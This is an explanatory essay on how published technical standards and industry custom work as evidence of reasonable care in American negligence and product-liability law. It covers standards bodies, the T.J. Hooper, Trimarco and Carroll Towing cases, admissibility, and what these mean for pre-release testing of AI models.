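# Technical standards as evidence of reasonable care, and what they mean for AI safety testing

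## Negligence law and the bodies that write technical standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to design, test or manage something. Engineers have written standards for screw threads, ladders and brakes, and in the past few years for artificial intelligence. Most are voluntary, so companies are not fined for ignoring them, but either side may cite one as evidence when someone is hurt and sues. The injured person may use it to show that the company skipped a test, and the company may use it to show that it ran every test listed. The court must then decide what the standard proves about whether the company took reasonable care.

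American courts mostly decide this question under the law of negligence, which makes a person or company liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, judges built much of tort law case by case, and most of it is state law, so the answer may differ between Pennsylvania and California. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care by default. Developers of the most powerful AI models therefore owe it too, whether or not a legislature has passed any law about AI.

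### What the injured person has to prove

In *A Tangled Webb*, Boehm lists the four elements of negligence that courts have long recited: duty, breach, causation and harm. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that each is more likely true than not. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury normally decides the other three elements.

Duty concerns whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care, and of what sort. It is often easy. A driver owes reasonable care to everyone else on the road; a doctor has to meet the level of care that prevails in the medical profession. The judge's ruling fixes the standard of care for the case. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. This "standard" is a legal measure, and no standards body writes it.)

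Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. Harm means an injury that the law recognizes, such as physical injury or property damage. Courts are more reluctant to recognize purely financial losses.

Technical standards matter most for the remaining element, breach, which means conduct that falls below the standard of care, because jurors otherwise have little to guide them. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), the official instruction for Massachusetts juries in road-accident cases, defines reasonable care as what "an ordinary and prudent person would exercise under the circumstances", and adds that the amount required grows with the likely harm. Most jurors drive, so they can apply this definition to a driver who was looking at a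 phone. But few of them know how many hours a prudent company spends trying to make a chatbot misbehave before releasing it, and the definition does not help them find out.

Law students learn a more exact version. In Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* it takes the form of an inequality. Pick a precaution that the defendant did not take and call its cost, or burden, B. Let P be the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution was a breach if

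B < P × L.

Suppose a $50,000 test would have caught a fault that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss (P × L) is $200,000, four times the burden of testing, so a reasonable company would have run the test. Trials almost never have numbers this precise, so the parties argue about each term with whatever evidence they can find.

A plaintiff can use a published standard to show that engineers already knew of the risk, which bears on the probability and severity of injury (P and L), and thought the precaution practical, which bears on its burden (B). In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) similarly describe standards as helping a court see which risks were foreseeable and which precautions were feasible. Standards can also matter to causation, since a test that would have missed the fault could not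 have prevented the injury. They usually have much less to do with harm, which is a question of medical bills and repair costs.

### Who writes standards

How much weight a document deserves depends partly on who wrote it and how, and the organizations differ more than their similar-looking acronyms suggest.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, calls itself a "non-regulatory agency". It measures things and publishes guidance, and it does not penalize companies for not following that guidance. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, NIST scientists worked on it for 15 months, published two drafts and gathered comments from more than 240 interested parties. However, NIST's own staff wrote the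 text, and no outside committee voted on it. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory can also develop formal American standards by canvassing interested parties for their votes, under rules in NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), so a NIST document may be either staff-written guidance or a standard put to a vote.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body that describes itself as independent. It has a secretariat in Geneva, and its national members nominate the experts who sit on its technical committees. Most of its income comes from selling its standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical technology. The two publish jointly on information technology, which is why AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 carry both names.

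The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organizations that write standards, after reviewing their procedures, and approves their standards as American National Standards. It writes no standards itself. According to ANSI's *Comment on Standards Developers' Procedures*, there are over 240 accredited organizations.

Four other standards bodies come up often in American litigation. ASTM International publishes test methods for materials and products. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, writes product safety standards, and its mark appears on many household appliances. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, publishes J3016, the source of the term "level 2" for a car that steers itself but needs a supervising driver. The IEEE, an engineers' association, writes standards for electrical and computing technology.

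### From draft to published standard

A consensus standard is one that a committee adopts under rules on balance, comment and voting. The ISO and IEC procedure is the most fully documented. ISO (2026) announced a single rulebook for both organizations, starting on 5 October 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages of the procedure. "Participating members" below are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in the committee.

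| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee chair shortens it | Two-thirds of those voting, and normally four or five members willing to send experts |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed length | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks per round | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
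| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favor, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote on the finished text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | Central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

The votes and the comment round take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths. Most of the remaining time goes into writing the draft and handling comments, since committees must respond to every one. A committee may skip the committee draft if its experts already agree, and it can go straight to publication if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. A project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months is cancelled automatically unless the committee gets its one extension of up to 12 months.

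Under a review system that starts in May 2027, a committee must confirm, revise or withdraw the first edition of a standard within five years of publication, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years. The committee may reopen the text at any time, but with a single confirmation it could in principle stay unchanged for 17 years. A juror may therefore be looking at wording that experts settled long before the accident.

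ISO and IEC can publish two kinds of document more quickly than a full International Standard. A Publicly Available Specification is for urgent market needs. It requires a simple majority in an eight-week ballot and lapses after six years at most. A Technical Specification is for subjects that are still developing. Both carry the same logos as an International Standard, so a lawyer may want to check which kind of document an expert witness is relying on.

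"Consensus" also requires less agreement than the word suggests. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description, and even opposition that does is not a veto. ANSI requires "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", in the definition that the LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes for people who write laser-safety standards.

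The American rules put more emphasis on who can take part. ANSI (2025) requires that participation be open to anyone with a direct and material interest. A standards developer announces the project, lists the draft for public comment, and tells each objector in writing what it did about the objection and why. If the objector is still dissatisfied, the objection goes to the committee, whose members may change their votes in response. ANSI's example of a sufficient vote is one in which a majority of the committee takes part and two-thirds of those voting are in favor. Objectors can then appeal on procedural grounds. Some standards bodies are less open and show their drafts only to members or to a selected group, according to the AI Standards Hub.

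For safety standards, ANSI's customary test of balance is that no single interest group, such as producers, holds more than a third of the committee's seats. This matters in a lawsuit because the defendant's own engineers may have helped to write the standard that the defendant says it met. The cap only partly addresses the suspicion that such a standard favors the defendant, because ANSI says that a process "should" have balance, allows other formulas, and doesn't require a test for domination by one group unless a participant complains in writing.

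### Four things that go by the name "standard"

Lawyers use the word "standard" loosely, and Hurwitz and Lu sort standards by origin. A company that makes bicycle helmets, for example, must obey the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's *regulation* on helmets. A committee may also have published a *consensus standard* on helmet testing, which the company can choose whether to follow. The company probably has an *internal policy* too, such as a rule that engineers test a sample from every batch. *Custom* is what helmet makers usually do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but make the final decision themselves.

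Documents move between these groups. Adobe released the PDF format in 1993 as its own specification and decided in 2007 to submit it to ISO, which published it as an international standard in 2008. An agency can also make a consensus standard mandatory by incorporating it into a regulation by reference. Even without a regulation, a customer's contract or an insurer's terms can make a voluntary standard close to compulsory for a company that wants the business.

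Standards can also be divided into performance standards and process standards. A performance standard sets a result that a product must reach in a specified test. For example, the federal helmet regulation sets "minimum performance criteria", as quoted by Hurwitz and Lu, and a laboratory can test whether a helmet meets them. A process standard describes how an organization should manage a risk but doesn't specify the result. One example is IEEE 7000, published in 2021, which sets out a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Two companies could follow it faithfully and end up with products of very different quality.

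The same difference also applies to the kinds of claim a plaintiff can bring. People injured by a product often sue on more than one theory, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty as the main ones. A negligence claim is about the company's conduct, while a strict product liability claim is about the product. For strict liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture of a particular unit, or the warnings. The two kinds of claim are less distinct in practice, and Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like rules that varies considerably from state to state. Still, if a company can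 show only that it followed a good process, that evidence is about its conduct and bears more directly on a negligence claim than on a claim that the product was defective.

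## Industry custom and the care a court may still demand

A company accused of carelessness often answers that everyone else in the business does the same. American courts treat that as relevant, but they don't have to accept it as a defense. They usually cite a decision about two tugboats for this rule.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day a gale was blowing, and the last barge in each tow began to leak off the New Jersey coast. Both barges sank after their crews got off.

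The cargo owners and the barge owner sued, and Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion on appeal. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) thought the tugs' masters had navigated well enough once they passed the breakwater, so the case against them depended on whether they should have sheltered there. Four other tows had sheltered there that afternoon, after their masters heard the government's morning weather broadcast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, predicting winds "becoming fresh to strong". Neither tug received it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and they didn't work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard such a report.

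The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers. He found the barges unseaworthy too, so the tugs were liable for only half the value of the lost barges. On appeal, Hand accepted that coastal carriers had no general custom of fitting radios. One line supplied them, and the rest relied on their crews to do so, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all". But he did not think this excused the lack of radios. A good receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of loaded barges could hardly maneuver once a storm arrived.

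Lawyers mostly remember the broad part of Hand's reasoning. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." The case did not need a rule that broad, because practice varied among carriers. Hand said that where some had thought radios necessary, the court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". This narrower point may matter more for an industry whose members disagree about safety, since one careful company's practice can be used as evidence against the others.

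Judges still rely on the opinion. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database page, lists 381 later citations across 89 courts, 67 of them in the past 25 years. But judges are reluctant to condemn a whole industry. In one of the listed decisions, a federal appeals court warned in 1996 against finding that all boat builders have lagged without good reason.

### When custom counts against the defendant

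Custom can also help the injured person. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented New York apartment when the sliding glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, which looks like tempered safety glass. New York's highest court ruled on his claim in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*.

Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof bathroom glass had been in common use since the early 1950s. Safety bulletins, including one from ANSI, had warned against plain glass around bathtubs. The most damaging evidence probably came from the landlords' own managing agent, who agreed that landlords installing new shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass since at least 1965. The jury assessed the damages at $400,000 and took off 40% for Trimarco's own carelessness. An intermediate court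 then dismissed the case, reasoning that even if other landlords were fitting safety glass, these landlords had no duty to replace an old door unless someone had warned them of the danger.

The highest court disagreed and held that the evidence of custom, with the rest of the proof, was enough to support a verdict. The court explained that a custom reflects the judgment of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn the safer way. The custom need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined that the defendant knew or should have known of it. The jury must also find the custom itself reasonable, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". The landlords could still argue that the custom covered new glass and theirs was old. The court left the jury to decide whether safety glass had become so cheap and easy to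 get that keeping the old door was unreasonable.

Trimarco lost his award because the trial judge had told the jury about a state law on safety glass that applied only to newer installations. Open Casebook's text of the opinion ends with an order for a new trial on liability.

### The Hand formula

Neither decision explains how to tell when an industry's usual practice is not careful enough. Hand offered a method fifteen years after *Hooper* in another barge case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). His inequality, B < P × L, compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the expected loss (P × L).

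In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside her. Two men working with a tug adjusted her lines badly. All six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant, or bargee, had left 21 hours earlier. The defendants argued that the barge's owner was therefore partly to blame.

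Hand went through a century of decisions about unattended vessels and found no general rule. He concluded that the care an owner must take depends on how likely the vessel is to break away, how much damage she would do, and how burdensome the precautions are. He put no numbers on these factors, and he counted more than money as a burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand first used the formula to judge the care taken by the barge's owner, who was claiming compensation and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The Second Circuit required a bargee on board only during daylight working hours, and said that if harbor custom let bargees go ashore at night, perhaps that custom should decide a case about an absence at night.

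Most precautions lower a risk without removing it, so the burden has to be less than the *drop* in expected loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

P₀ is the probability of the accident without the precaution, and P₁ is the probability with it. Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to run a $400,000 safety test before it releases a model. Without the test, there is a 1% chance (P₀) of an accident costing $200 million, an expected loss of $2 million. The test would cut the chance to 0.6% (P₁) and the expected loss to $1.2 million. It would save $800,000 in expectation, twice its cost, so leaving it out is negligent even if no competitor runs it. Suppose a second test would also cost $400,000 but only cut the chance from 0.6% to 0.5%. It would save $200,000 in expectation, half its cost, so the company can reasonably skip it.

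This calculation is easy because the probabilities are made up. The first test breaks even at a risk reduction of 0.2 percentage points. An expert witness who thinks the true figure is 0.4 and one who thinks it is 0.1 will reach opposite conclusions, and for a new kind of system there may be no accident records to show who is right. The formula also doesn't set a dollar value on a death, and it treats a dollar lost by a bystander as equal to a dollar saved by the company. Some tort scholars object to that equal treatment because they think the purpose of negligence law is fairness between people, not the lowest total cost.

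Another gap is that the formula applies to one party at a time, but often either of two parties could have prevented the accident. In *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, Posner (1993) suggested dividing the blame in inverse proportion to what prevention would have cost each party. If a barge owner could have prevented an accident for $1,000 and a dock operator for $2,000, the barge owner would pay two-thirds of the damages. Another judge on the case, Harlington Wood, agreed with the result but said he was no expert in economics and preferred the traditional approach to comparing fault.

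### The argument for deferring to custom

*Rodi Yachts* also helps explain when a court should trust custom. A barge had slipped its moorings in a Chicago canal and hit a dock and two boats, causing about $100,000 of damage. By custom, barge owners tied up their barges and dock operators checked the ropes afterwards. Posner thought this custom could not be a defense against the owners of the boats, who had no dealings with the barge trade. But in the dispute between the barge owner and the dock operator, he told the trial judge to concentrate on which of them had departed from the custom, and not to feel obliged to work out the costs and benefits of barge transport "from the ground up".

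The law professor Richard Epstein defends custom in a wide range of tort and contract settings. He examined its theory and history in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), an article on Hand's case, and later reaffirmed his defense in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*.

The general argument for deferring to industry custom assumes that firms know what precautions cost, that the people at risk can bargain over safety by paying more for it or going elsewhere, and that firms do the same work often enough to notice and drop bad practices. If all of this holds, the usual practice is probably about right, and a jury that has seen one accident is likely to set a worse standard.

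Firms tend to know their own costs. In Posner's example, a barge owner knows the weight of the barge and therefore how much rope it needs. But the cost of a precaution is only one side of the inequality. When the losses fall on strangers, a firm has less reason to find out how large they are, and in a young industry it may be unable to. An AI company may know exactly what a safety test costs and still have little idea how much risk the test removes.

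Customers who fear injury may leave or insist on a lower price, so a firm has a reason to protect them even if nobody can sue. The owners of the damaged boats had no such influence, and Posner concluded that only liability could make the barge trade take their losses into account. People who have never dealt with an AI developer are in the same position if someone uses its model to attack their computers. Even customers have limited bargaining power when there are only a few suppliers with similar practices, and it helps them very little if they can't tell which products were made carefully.

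An industry learns little from experience when accidents are rare. Barges broke loose often enough for Hand to discuss thirteen earlier decisions on the subject in *Carroll Towing*. But suppose five AI companies all skip the test in the example above, and each runs an independent 1% risk of the accident every year. The chance that none of them has the accident is about 95% in the first year and still about 60% over ten years. All five could then honestly cite a decade without an accident as evidence that the test was unnecessary. Hurwitz and Lu make a related point about AI. They argue that custom is valuable largely because it reflects what people have learned, and that customs around a new technology have had little time to accumulate such knowledge.

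So the argument for deferring to custom works well for firms that deal with one another repeatedly over familiar risks. It is much weaker for a handful of companies with a new technology that could harm people who aren't their customers. Whether deference would also slow the adoption of better methods is a separate question. Even in such an industry, a plaintiff can still use custom against a company that did less than its competitors, as in *Trimarco*.

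### Why doctors are different

In medicine, custom largely is the standard of care. Pearson's *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* describes the "well-nigh universal rule" in the United States that a doctor is liable for negligence only if he or she falls short of the skill and care common among reputable, average doctors of the same school of practice. Expert witnesses tell the jury what such doctors do, and the jury normally can't decide that those doctors should all have done more.

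One reason is that experts disagree. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a doctor who follows a minority school of thought has taken due care even if most other doctors vehemently disagree with it. Another reason is that the profession polices itself. Hurwitz and Lu note that this rule mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whose members can face discipline from a licensing body as well as a lawsuit.

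Courts have sometimes overridden doctors anyway, most famously in *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington State case. Ophthalmologists did not routinely give patients under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. According to a 1998 Vermont decision excerpted by Go Syfert, the Washington court held that it could set the standard of care itself, and that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law for following their profession's practice. According to a 1995 Illinois decision on the same page, professional custom indicates due care but does not conclusively establish it, so the rule may be less uniform than Pearson's phrase suggests.

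It is harder to say whether the decision was good. Besides the price of one pressure test, the burden of screening includes testing everyone else of that age and following up the healthy people who get a worrying result. The reading list in UNLV's *Beyond Custom* includes a 1996 paper on the cost-effectiveness of glaucoma screening and a 1989 law review comment that calls on judges to defer to medical practice guidelines.

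### Are AI developers professionals?

Courts could judge AI developers by either rule. Choi, a law professor who works on software safety, lays out both.

If developers are ordinary defendants, they owe reasonable care. Everyone who builds models, from an unpaid hobbyist to a highly paid expert, must know what a reasonably prudent model-builder would know, and following industry practice is no excuse if the whole industry lags. But Choi doesn't think developers would have to use cutting-edge research that has not become established in practice. That complicates the example of the $400,000 test that no competitor runs, because the company would argue that the test was still research, while the plaintiff would call it a known precaution that everybody skipped. Hand's tug case was easy on this point because suitable radios were already cheap and one line was using them.

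If developers are professionals like doctors, they owe only customary care. The company in the example would then probably win, because running the test was not customary. Choi thinks customary care is arguably the better fit for now, because practices are changing quickly, companies and uses differ a great deal, and a court that picked one approach as the reasonable one might pick wrongly. Even under this standard, developers' experts would have to describe industry practice in open court, which would make it more public, and a court could still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. He suggests compiling lists of these, as some organizations have begun to do for cybersecurity.

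Whether AI developers are treated as ordinary employees or as professionals would also affect insurance and licensing. Employers share liability for the negligence of ordinary employees, so AI companies would have reason to insure against it and perhaps to hand risky work to contractors. Professionals would probably need their own malpractice insurance, individually or in groups, and Choi points out that no such product exists for AI developers. Many commentators also think a profession needs licensing. Choi isn't convinced, though he accepts that licenses would help keep out unqualified people.

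Hurwitz and Lu see the lack of licensing as a more serious problem. Many branches of engineering require a license, but computer science doesn't. They compare developers to the medical-device representatives who advise surgeons during operations. Judging the representatives as professionals is hard to justify because they don't belong to the medical profession. But they may know more about the device than the surgeon does, so it is also awkward to leave the technical questions to a jury's general sense of what is reasonable.

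The argument for the ordinary rule seems stronger for AI developers, at least until there is a body that can discipline them, as a medical board can discipline a careless doctor who escapes liability by following custom. Where only a few companies build the most capable models, a "school of practice" might also be the habits of a single firm.

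## How a standard gets before a jury

A published standard can help a plaintiff or a defendant only if the judge lets the jury hear about it. The traditional obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which excludes most out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that they are true. The concern is that the committee members who wrote the standard are not in court, so a lawyer cannot cross-examine them about how they know something and whether they might be wrong. A manual that calls for four clips on a cable is therefore hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to prove that a safe cable needs four clips.

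### Safety codes as support for an expert

In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained in detail how a safety code can overcome this objection. In June 1958, workers at a New Jersey paper mill were using a crane to move a heavy wire carriage. It hung from a sling designed by an engineer at Beloit Iron Works, which had made the mill's paper machine. The mill's ironworkers, supervised by a Beloit engineer, had mistakenly built the sling with 5/8-inch cable instead of 3/4-inch, and had fastened each end with only two clips, both made for 3/4-inch cable. The cable slipped out of its clips and the carriage fell, killing Robert McComish and injuring Robert Toman.

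The plaintiffs' expert, engineer Isaac Stewart, testified that the clips were too large, too few and badly spaced. He pointed to five manuals, one from a steel company and four from the US armed forces. All five called for at least three clips on that cable, each smaller than 3/4 inch. The trial judge admitted the manuals, and the plaintiffs won a total of $176,500.

An intermediate court then ordered a new trial against Beloit. It treated the manuals like learned treatises, which New Jersey did not accept as proof. A lawyer could read from a treatise to contradict a witness who recognized it as an authority, but could not put the treatise into evidence.

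The Supreme Court of New Jersey reinstated the verdict against Beloit. It reasoned that a treatise usually contains one expert's opinion, while a safety code ordinarily has the approval of a significant part of an industry. It also stressed that the plaintiffs had used the manuals to support Stewart's opinion about proper care, not as law or scientific truth. Stewart had identified them as examples of accepted practice.

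The argument from consensus is a little weak on these facts, since a steel company and the armed forces are not an industry committee. A committee would also be no more available for questioning in court than a single author. Stewart's presence in court is a better answer to the hearsay objection, because Beloit's lawyers could question him about the manuals. It probably also helped that the defendants' own expert had accepted three of the five as authorities during cross-examination.

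The court left the practical details to trial judges. A judge may give the jury the whole code or only the relevant passage, or may have someone read the passage aloud. If the other side had no warning, the judge should give it time to look for qualifications elsewhere in the document, and must admit any that it offers. The judge should also remove anything prejudicial and irrelevant to the case. Defendants can use codes too. The court cited a Florida decision that let an electric company show that its power lines met the minimum height in a national safety code. The court acknowledged that courts elsewhere disagreed, but called the view that codes should be excluded "unrealistic".

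### Why a voluntary standard is relevant

Even if hearsay is no obstacle, a defendant can argue that a standard it had no obligation to follow is irrelevant. A manufacturer made that argument to the Supreme Court of Oregon in *Hansen v. Abrasive Engineering and Mfg* (1993). Timothy Hansen's employer had taught him to clean a wood-sanding machine by reaching between the sanding heads and holding a brush against the moving belt. One night the belt pulled in his glove and took off most of his left hand. He sued the machine's maker for leaving out safety features, relying partly on advisory standards from ANSI. He lost because the jury put 60% of the blame on him and 40% on the manufacturer.

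On appeal, the manufacturer argued that the ANSI standards were irrelevant because they were not binding. The Supreme Court of Oregon disagreed, reasoning that an advisory standard may show what people in the industry agree is reasonable, and so could help the jury decide whether the manufacturer had taken reasonable care. The court treated the ANSI standards as some evidence of the industry's custom, and said that departing from custom is a test of negligence but not a conclusive one.

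This reasoning assumes that a standard describes what firms actually do. That is often true of an old standard for sanding machines. But a committee can publish a standard before most firms follow it, and then the standard shows what some experts recommended rather than custom.

A document also has to be specific enough that someone could violate it. *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability* (Biddle, Green and colleagues) describes two cases about Responsible Care, a program in which chemical companies promise to follow safety principles. In *Lescs v. Dow Chemical* (1999), a federal appeals court considered promises such as making health and safety a priority in planning. It said that this language "paints with a broad brush" and found little in it that counted as a recognizable standard. An Alabama federal court reached a similar result in *Robbins v. Eastman Chemical* (1995), where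 the program's documents did not require any particular method of unloading chemicals.

Biddle and colleagues suggest that trade associations call their documents "guidelines" or "principles" instead of standards, and state that each company must use its own judgment. They don't promise that this will work. Some of the vagueness in industry documents may therefore be deliberate, since a committee worried about lawsuits has a reason to write a less useful standard.

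### A survey of 107 cases

*McComish* and *Hansen* are two decisions among many. To get a broader picture, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions. They looked for cases with "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", cases about liability that mentioned IEEE standards, and discussions of safer alternative designs that also mentioned ANSI, ASTM or safety standards. They read the results and kept the 107 cases with a substantive discussion of a standard's relevance.

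They summarized each case, wrote memos on the main issues and prepared detailed outlines. They then had ChatGPT 5.2 Pro use this material to look for further patterns and write the first draft of the survey and of the article's discussion of AI. They asked it whether it was making anything up, and also told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. They then revised the draft themselves.

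The article still contains some errors. One footnote merges two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into a single case and assigns it to a Michigan court. Another attributes a decision of Mississippi's intermediate appeals court to the state's highest court. These mistakes don't make the overall pattern wrong, but they are a good reason to read an opinion before relying on the article's account of it.

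Hurwitz and Lu mainly found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of reasonable care, and rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself to prove negligence. They were most surprised that courts often handle standards as a problem of evidence. The parties argue less about whether a standard defines reasonable care than about whether it would help or mislead the jury.

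They caution that the sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric analysis. Because it mixes many jurisdictions and several kinds of claim, they offer it as a source of categories and recurring questions, and they don't report how many of the 107 cases went each way. Searching written opinions may also exaggerate the surprising prominence of arguments about evidence, whatever decides most disputes in practice. Judges write opinions when they rule on motions to exclude evidence, while juries give verdicts without reasons and most settlements leave no opinion.

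The most useful product of the survey is a checklist of seven questions:

1. Is the claim for negligence, strict liability or both?
2. What is the party trying to prove with the standard?
3. Who wrote it, and how?
4. Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
5. Was it published before or after the events in the case?
6. Is the dispute really about whether an expert's method is reliable?
7. Does a statute give compliance a special effect, such as a presumption that the product was not defective?

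### The claim and the purpose

Evidence about good practice is usually relevant in a negligence case, but strict liability is about the product, not the company's conduct. Hurwitz and Lu report that, for this reason, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer in a strict liability case cannot use its compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that a design was not defective. The court thought such evidence would distract the jury from the product by drawing attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to what a standards body would think.

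California takes a middle position. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, the state's highest court allowed evidence of industry custom in a strict liability case to help show whether another design was feasible and what it would cost, but not as a defense that the company had been careful.

The usefulness of an industry standard also depends on the type of defect. If a plaintiff claims that one unit was made incorrectly, the jury compares it with the manufacturer's own design, so a standard adds little. A standard is much more useful when the plaintiff challenges the design itself, because the jury then needs to know whether a safer one was possible.

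A standard can also be evidence of whether a company was honest. According to Hurwitz and Lu, a Maryland federal court in *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023) let experts testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting ASTM standards without testing whether it did. To use a standard this way, the plaintiff only has to show that the company claimed to meet it and had no basis for the claim, whether or not the standard is any good.

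### Standards published after the product

Lawsuits often begin many years after a company designed its product, and by then a newer standard may exist. Two decisions suggest that a plaintiff can more easily use the newer standard to show what was possible at the time of the design than to show what people knew then.

*Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc.* (2002), decided by the Court of Appeals of Mississippi, concerned a 1993 fire at a paint store. A small fan had short-circuited, and a circuit breaker made in 1974 had failed to cut the power. Under Mississippi law, the plaintiffs had to prove that the manufacturer knew of the defect in 1974, or should have known from information reasonably available at the time. They said the breaker's moving parts could bind, and that engineers already knew about this problem.

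Their expert, Mark Halpin, was 35 years old and had been a child in 1974. He tried to work backwards from a 1980 IEEE standard that discussed friction in breakers. The IEEE revised its standards every five years. Halpin said work on the 1980 edition must have finished by about the middle of 1978, so the revision cycle would have begun in 1973. But he admitted that he couldn't be certain anyone knew about binding that early. The Court of Appeals of Mississippi held that the trial judge had properly excluded this opinion, because how often a committee revises its standards doesn't show what the old standards contained. Halpin could have solved the problem by reading them. The evidence rules let an expert rely on what he learns before the trial, including inadmissible material, if others in his field reasonably rely on such material.

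The plaintiffs found a 1975 edition of the standard but produced it at noon on the last day of the trial. Mississippi's hearsay exception for learned treatises requires a party to disclose a treatise to the other side before using it to question its own witness. The plaintiffs had disclosed only a 1986 edition with the same wording, and the court held that the judge could exclude the older one. The reason was late disclosure, although Hurwitz and Lu present the case as a warning about when a standard is published. The court added at the end that even if the jury had seen the 1975 standard, its publication would not have proved that knowledge of binding was widespread in the industry before 1975.

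That is correct but incomplete, because some of the people who drafted a standard that appeared in 1975 must have known about the problem earlier. A better-prepared plaintiff could look for dated drafts and comments, or for evidence that the defendant's engineers had sat on the committee.

The Eighth Circuit's *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (2008) involved a scissors lift, a work platform that rises on a folding frame. Doyle Sappington, a carpenter, was working on one near its full height of 26 feet when he reversed it into a hole in a concrete floor. It tipped over, and he later died of his injuries. Skyjack made the lift in 1995. Two years later it made a model with "pothole protection", a pair of bars that drop down beside the wheels. The bars reduce the gap under the lift from 3¼ inches to ¾ of an inch, so the lift doesn't fall as far if a wheel goes into a hole.

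The family said Skyjack should have used this design in 1995. Their expert, engineer James Blundell, cited an ANSI standard from 1999. The standard did not name pothole protection, but it required a lift to stay upright in a drop-off test, and Blundell said every manufacturer had added the feature to pass. As Hurwitz and Lu explain, the court allowed him to use the later standard to support the claim that a safer design was feasible. He was not using it to show what the industry generally accepted in 1995.

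A 1999 standard still can't show by itself what a company could have built four years earlier, but the family had other evidence of that. One competitor had used pothole protection as early as 1987, and Skyjack had discussed the need for it in its own memos since January 1995. An AI testing standard published after an accident would need similar support, such as an earlier paper describing the test or evidence that another developer was already running it.

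### Who wrote it

Hurwitz and Lu found that courts pay attention to how a standard came about. This helped the plaintiff in *Bhoodai v. Garant-Maschinenhandel GmbH*, a 2022 case in the Middle District of Georgia. Tulsie Bhoodai was feeding paper into a bag-making machine when the rollers caught his left hand and badly injured three fingers. He said the safety guard was down. His expert measured the opening under the guard at 52.4 millimeters and said that a 20-millimeter opening would have met an ISO standard and prevented the injury. The German manufacturer's expert replied that foreign standards do not determine what is safe in the United States.

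The judge allowed Bhoodai's expert to testify. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the judge regarded ISO's procedure for developing standards as a reason to consider them reliable and relevant. He also said he would not tell the jury that breaking an ISO standard is automatically a breach of the duty of care.

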